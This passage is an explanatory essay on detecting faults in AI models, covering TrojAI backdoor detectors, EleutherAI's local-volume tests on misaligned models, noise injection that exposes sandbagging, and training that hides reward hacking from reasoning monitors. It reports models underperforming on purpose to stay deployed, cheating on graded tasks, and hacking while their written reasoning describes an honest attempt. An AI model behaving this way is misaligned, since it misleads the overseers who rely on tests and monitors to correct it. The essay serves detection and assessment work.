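The histogram design's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.98 depending on the type of model, but the models were only partly responsible. A low score may mean only that the assessor measured the wrong statistics. In the first malware round, where histograms scored 0.67, summary figures scored 0.99. The histogram method's designers suspect that it discards too much information and should have taken the order of the layers into account. Their network that read the raw weights instead scored 0.80 in that round. Selected weights were nearly useless on object-detection models in 2023, but the best competing detector scored 0.93, so the trojans had left some detectable trace.

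A detector can have a high AUROC and still give unreliable probabilities. In the second round with trial-and-error agents, the selected-weights design ranked models well, with an AUROC of 0.89, but its cross-entropy was 0.69, no better than answering 50% every time. In the third malware round, the summary figures had an AUROC of 0.72 and a cross-entropy of 0.97, worse than answering 50%. Reese and colleagues attribute such scores to a few confident mistakes. An answer that gives the truth a probability of 1 in 1,000 adds 6.9 to the total, about as much as ten answers of 50%. An assessor could use these detectors to decide which models to inspect first, but could not copy their probabilities into a certificate.

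The right way to read the weights also depends on the models' starting weights. Because the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary, the same trojan may be in different places in two networks. One remedy is to sort the weights in each table by size before comparing them. For models that started from random weights, sorting raised the linear classifier's AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 on one image task and from 0.44 to 0.90 on another. In TrojAI's image-classification round, models typically started from a public pretrained network, so their units were already lined up and sorting discarded useful information. It lowered the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one type of network and from 0.98 to 0.81 for another.

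### Why the signal fades in large models

The summary-figures detector became less accurate as the models grew, with the dataset and type of trigger held fixed. Reese and colleagues think a large network can spread a trojan over many slight weight changes, whereas a small one needs larger changes to individual weights. They expect the same problem when a network is much bigger than its task requires.

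A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that a trojan adds a fixed total *S* to the weights, however many there are, and that the weights otherwise vary independently with a standard deviation of σ. Among clean models, the sum of *N* weights varies by σ × √*N*, so

size of the signal, in standard deviations = *S* / (σ × √*N*)

If the signal is 3 standard deviations in a small model, it is 0.3 in a model with 100 times as many weights. With normally distributed scores, the AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.58. Real detectors use many statistics instead of one sum, but any average over all the weights dilutes a fixed change in the same way.

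Reese and colleagues warn that other factors may contribute to the decline. A larger model yields more statistics, so the classifier needs more labelled examples to learn which ones matter. Different types of network are also hard to compare. Whatever the cause, an assessor cannot apply an error rate measured on small models to a large one.

### Whether a good score carries over

The programme's testers looked for signs that detectors had memorised the models they were trained on. One team's second, third and fourth submissions to the February 2021 image round did very well on the labelled models but badly on both secret sets. Its next submission did worse on the labelled models but better on the secret ones, and it beat the round's target. The team would have had reason to prefer the earlier versions if it had seen only the results on the labelled models.

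A team that submits many times can also learn about the test set from its own scores. A detector tuned to the test set in this way should do noticeably worse on the holdout set, but the testers found no significant gap between the two.

Detectors were often specialised to one round. Detectors from three image-classification rounds, held in August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021, were each tested on the models from the other two. Those that did well in August were poor or only slightly useful on the later models. One team's detectors did well in December but badly on the models from both other rounds, and no December detector did well on the February models.

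By February, one team had detectors that worked on that round's models, did well on August's and did reasonably on December's. Reese and colleagues count this as a success for the programme. However, the teams already knew the older models, so the result shows that a detector can handle several known kinds of model at once. An assessor needs a detector that works on a new kind of model, and in these trials detectors consistently did poorly on new kinds, even though the task stayed the same and only a few months passed between rounds.

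Applying a method to a different task was even harder. Methods that worked on images often failed on language, and teams had to do a lot of work to adapt them.

### Clean models with faults of their own

TrojAI also found faults that nobody had planted. A model may learn a wrong association from its training data, for example that cows always stand on grass. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural trojans", because an attacker who discovers one may be able to use it like a planted trigger.

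A blind trial has to use the same definition of a fault as the certificate, because the definition changes the false positive rate. A model labeled "clean" is one that nobody tampered with, but it may still have a natural trojan, a hidden trigger that arose in ordinary training. Suppose a detector flags 10 of 100 clean models, and 8 of those 10 turn out to have natural trojans, while the 90 it didn't flag have none. If a flag means that somebody tampered with the model, the false positive rate is 10%. If it means that the model has an exploitable hidden trigger, the detector wrongly flagged 2 of the 92 models without one, a rate of about 2%.

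*Trigger inversion* can resolve a doubtful case by working backwards from a model to find an input pattern that sets off the fault. It needs far more computation than reading weight statistics, but Reese and colleagues think it was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as models grew. It also produces evidence that other people can check, whereas a weight detector gives only a probability. If adding the recovered pattern to fresh inputs makes the model misbehave, the fault is real, whether or not anybody planted it.

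Neither approach solves the problem for large language models. The final report describes these models as a security crisis, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger may be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. Even when a trojan was found, no method in the programme could remove it and leave users certain that the model was clean. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations set up a dedicated testing team or a certification body, check where their data and models came from, and monitor models in use.

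### Local volume as a sign of misalignment

A misaligned model may have no trigger to find, so researchers have also looked for more general signs. The non-profit research group EleutherAI developed a way to estimate a network's *local volume*, the size of the region around its trained weights in which its behaviour stays similar. The group thought that small changes to the weights might alter behaviour more in a model engaged in hidden strategising, which would give it a smaller local volume.

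In 2025, EleutherAI tested this idea on POSER, a benchmark that includes deliberately misaligned models. The POSER paper had already reported a method that worked well on the benchmark. The method adds a random pattern to a model's *activations*, the numbers that its layers pass on while processing an input, and measures how much the model's answers change. When EleutherAI repeated the test, the answers of misaligned models changed more than those of aligned ones once the strength of the pattern reached about 14 on a scale from 0 to 20.

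To measure local volume, EleutherAI instead moved the weights in random directions and recorded how far they could go before the outputs changed by a set amount of *KL divergence*, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The group expected the misaligned models to be more sensitive than the aligned ones, but they were slightly less sensitive. The difference was too small to separate the two kinds of model well.

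The group also tested local volume for mechanistic anomaly detection, calculating a volume for each input to try to find inputs that a model handles unusually.

| Score | Average AUROC | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Small local volume | 0.380 | 8 |
| Unusual pattern of distances in a fixed set of weight directions | 0.572 | 10 |
| Unusual activations | 0.762 | 10 |

An AUROC of 0.380 is worse than guessing, so unusual inputs tended to have larger volumes than ordinary ones. Reversing the rule would raise the score to 0.620 on the same datasets, which is still well below 0.762. Anyone who reverses a rule after seeing the results also has to confirm it on new data.

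EleutherAI's explanation is that weights compress the training data in a complicated way that people cannot interpret, so sensitivity to changes in them is not informative. The group dropped this line of research and turned to studying how changes in the training data affect a model, since people can read the data.

This explanation seems incomplete. The method that succeeded on POSER also used a random pattern, and a random direction in the activations has no obvious meaning either. TrojAI's detectors found trojans in small models from the weights alone, without interpreting those weights.

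The size of the disturbance may matter more. EleutherAI gives 0.01 as an example of its target KL divergence, roughly the effect of changing an answer's probability from 50% to 57%. Activation noise separated the models only when it was strong, so the experiment compared strong activation noise with what was probably much weaker weight noise. EleutherAI ruled out two other differences by measuring both disturbances with KL divergence and restricting the weight noise to the layer that POSER had used, and the methods still disagreed. Another check would be to strengthen the weight noise until it changes the outputs as much as activation noise of strength 14 does. If the models still looked alike, EleutherAI's explanation would be more convincing. If they separated, the earlier failure would be due to the small size of the disturbance rather than to the use of weights, although a disturbance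 that large would no longer measure a local volume.

### Using noise to reveal hidden abilities

Adding strong noise to a model's weights has worked better for detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Noise should rarely help a model that is already doing its best. If a model is holding back, the noise may damage whatever causes the underperformance before it damages the underlying ability, which would raise the score.

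Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tested this as follows:

1. Measure the model's score on a set of questions, and call it *b*.
2. Add a random number to each weight and measure the score again.
3. Repeat with stronger and stronger noise, in about 100 steps, up to the level where the model stops making sense.
4. Go through the whole range five times with different random numbers, and call the best score *m*.
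5. Calculate the improvement ratio, *m*/*b*.

The tests used three kinds of sandbagging. Some models were told to answer wrongly. Others had been trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Mistral Large, which had no such training, was told to do its best but came across a developer's note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well on a maths test. In the control version, the note said it would not be deployed if it did poorly.

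| Model | Questions | Cause of sandbagging | Ratio, normal | Ratio, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Hazardous knowledge | Instruction | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | General knowledge | Instruction | 1.03 | 1.56 |
| Phi-3-medium | School science | Instruction | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Mistral-7B | Hazardous knowledge | Password | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| DeepSeek-7B | School maths | Password | 1.00 | 5.00 |
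| Mistral Large | School maths | Developer's note | 1.08 | 1.52 |

Across all 24 combinations of model and test, the highest average ratio for a normal model was 1.14 and the lowest for a sandbagging one was 1.18. A simple classifier using only the ratio was right 96.2% of the time on models left out of its training. The gap between 1.14 and 1.18 is narrow, though, and could easily close on a new model. Even normal models have somewhat inflated ratios, because the ratio uses the best of about 500 noisy scores, and a few of these will beat the baseline by luck.

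The largest ratio, 10.29 for Phi-3-medium, may not reflect any recovered knowledge. No score can exceed 100%, so the model must have started below 10%. Random guessing gets 25% on questions with four options, so noise could have multiplied the score several times just by making the model guess. A score that far below chance also reveals the sandbagging before any noise is added. A more sophisticated sandbagging model would imitate a weaker model and stay above 25%.

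The maths results are better evidence because the answers are numbers, so guessing rarely works. The sandbagging ratios in maths ranged from 1.5 to 5.0. Tice and colleagues also report that noise brought out Mistral Large's full performance. This is a stronger finding than a high ratio, but it rests on a single measurement.

A large improvement under noise is good evidence that a model was holding back. The lack of one is much weaker evidence of honesty, because Tice and colleagues expect noise to disrupt sandbagging only sometimes. All these figures come from the team that devised the method. EleutherAI later got poor results with weight noise, but it was studying misalignment rather than sandbagging and used much smaller disturbances, so its results neither confirm nor refute the method. A convincing independent trial would include models that imitate a weaker model and hide from the testers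 which models were sandbagging.

An outside assessor could use the method without reading the weights, because the developer only has to add noise and rerun the test. The method takes about 500 runs of the test for each set of questions.

### From planted faults to natural ones

Nearly all the error rates above come from planted faults. Suppose the detector from the earlier base-rate example, with its 5% false positive rate, catches 90% of planted faults but only 30% of natural ones. An alarm then multiplies the odds of a natural fault by 6 instead of 18. A clean result is weakened even more, dividing the odds by only 1.4 instead of 9.5. Anyone who relied on the 90% figure would take a nearly uninformative clean result as strong reassurance.

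One reason to expect such a drop is that researchers often plant a fault by briefly retraining a finished model. Tice and colleagues note that this changes a network's existing mechanisms only slightly, and they doubt that detection methods which work by retraining a model would succeed against sandbagging that develops naturally. The same doubt applies to their own password-locked models and to the TrojAI detector that subtracted a reference model. If the fault arose during the original training, the reference model may have it too, and the subtraction would remove the evidence.

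Natural faults may also appear under different conditions from planted ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* compares two experiments. In 2025 Owain Evans and others trained a model to write insecure code, and it became harmful in general. For example, it advised a bored user to try expired medicines. In August 2026 Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude, "Hacker Opus", on the worst training environments they could find, many of them tasks that rewarded cheating. It cheated on graded tasks but was no worse than the ordinary version on requests unrelated to hacking or grading, and it refused, for instance, to help with a terrorist plot. It complied with such harmful requests only when it was told in the prompt that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

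A detector based on a few ethical questions would catch the model trained on insecure code but miss Hacker Opus. Hacker Opus is probably closer to a natural fault, because its behaviour arose from flawed training tasks and nobody specified it in advance. Models like this, and cases like Mistral Large's response to the developer's note, make better test cases than faults that researchers specify in advance, although researchers still chose the conditions that produced them. A trial that includes several kinds of fault can report a detection rate for each. The lowest rate is a more cautious guide to an unknown fault than the average, but a natural fault may still be harder to detect than any of the planted ones.

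### When training changes the signal

Even a detector that works on natural faults can stop working if later training affects the evidence it uses. For example, developers monitor models' written reasoning for signs of *reward hacking*, getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. If training also acts on that reasoning, a model may learn to hack without any sign of it in the reasoning.

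Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the size of this effect, and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's reasoning. Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

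These figures are consistent if the number of hacks also rose by 26%. For every 100 hacks at the start, the model mentioned about 89 and left out 11. By the end there were 126, of which it mentioned about 80 and left out 46, roughly four times as many as before. The number of hacks it mentioned therefore fell by only a tenth, so most of the 61% drop must come from the model using fewer telltale words about each hack it mentioned.

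A monitor that counted hacking-related words would have shown a large improvement while the real problem got worse. A monitor that caught every hack the model mentioned would have missed 11.2% of hacks at the start of training and 36.4% at the end. A certificate based on the rate early in training would have understated the final share of missed hacks by a factor of about three.

Google also examined a comparable run that excluded the reasoning from scoring. The model mentioned hacks at about the same rate throughout that run. Google takes this as evidence that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the change, although the evidence comes from one small run and one comparison.

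The commentary *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google's policy of not training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. This may not be enough, because other training pressures can have a similar effect. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained open models on tasks with exploitable flaws. They added a KL penalty, a common technique that discourages a model from drifting far from its earlier outputs. Although the penalty was not aimed at talk of hacking, the model trained with it learned to hack while its written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

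Training can also make the evidence more reliable. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues first taught a model to acknowledge when a hint in the prompt had influenced its answer. They then trained it on tasks that rewarded wrong answers marked by other kinds of hint. Afterwards, the model exploited a hint without saying so in 6% of its responses, compared with 88% for a model that had skipped the first step. The model acknowledged a hint's influence in 8% of cases before the first step, 42% after it, and 94% by the end. A monitor could now see when the model exploited a hint, although the model had not necessarily become less willing to do so.

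The false negative rate of a monitor that reads a model's reasoning therefore depends partly on how developers trained the model. An assessor who relies on such a monitor would need to know which penalties and rewards could have influenced the reasoning. The assessor would also need to measure the rate again after each later stage of training, using tasks where the solution itself reveals a hack.
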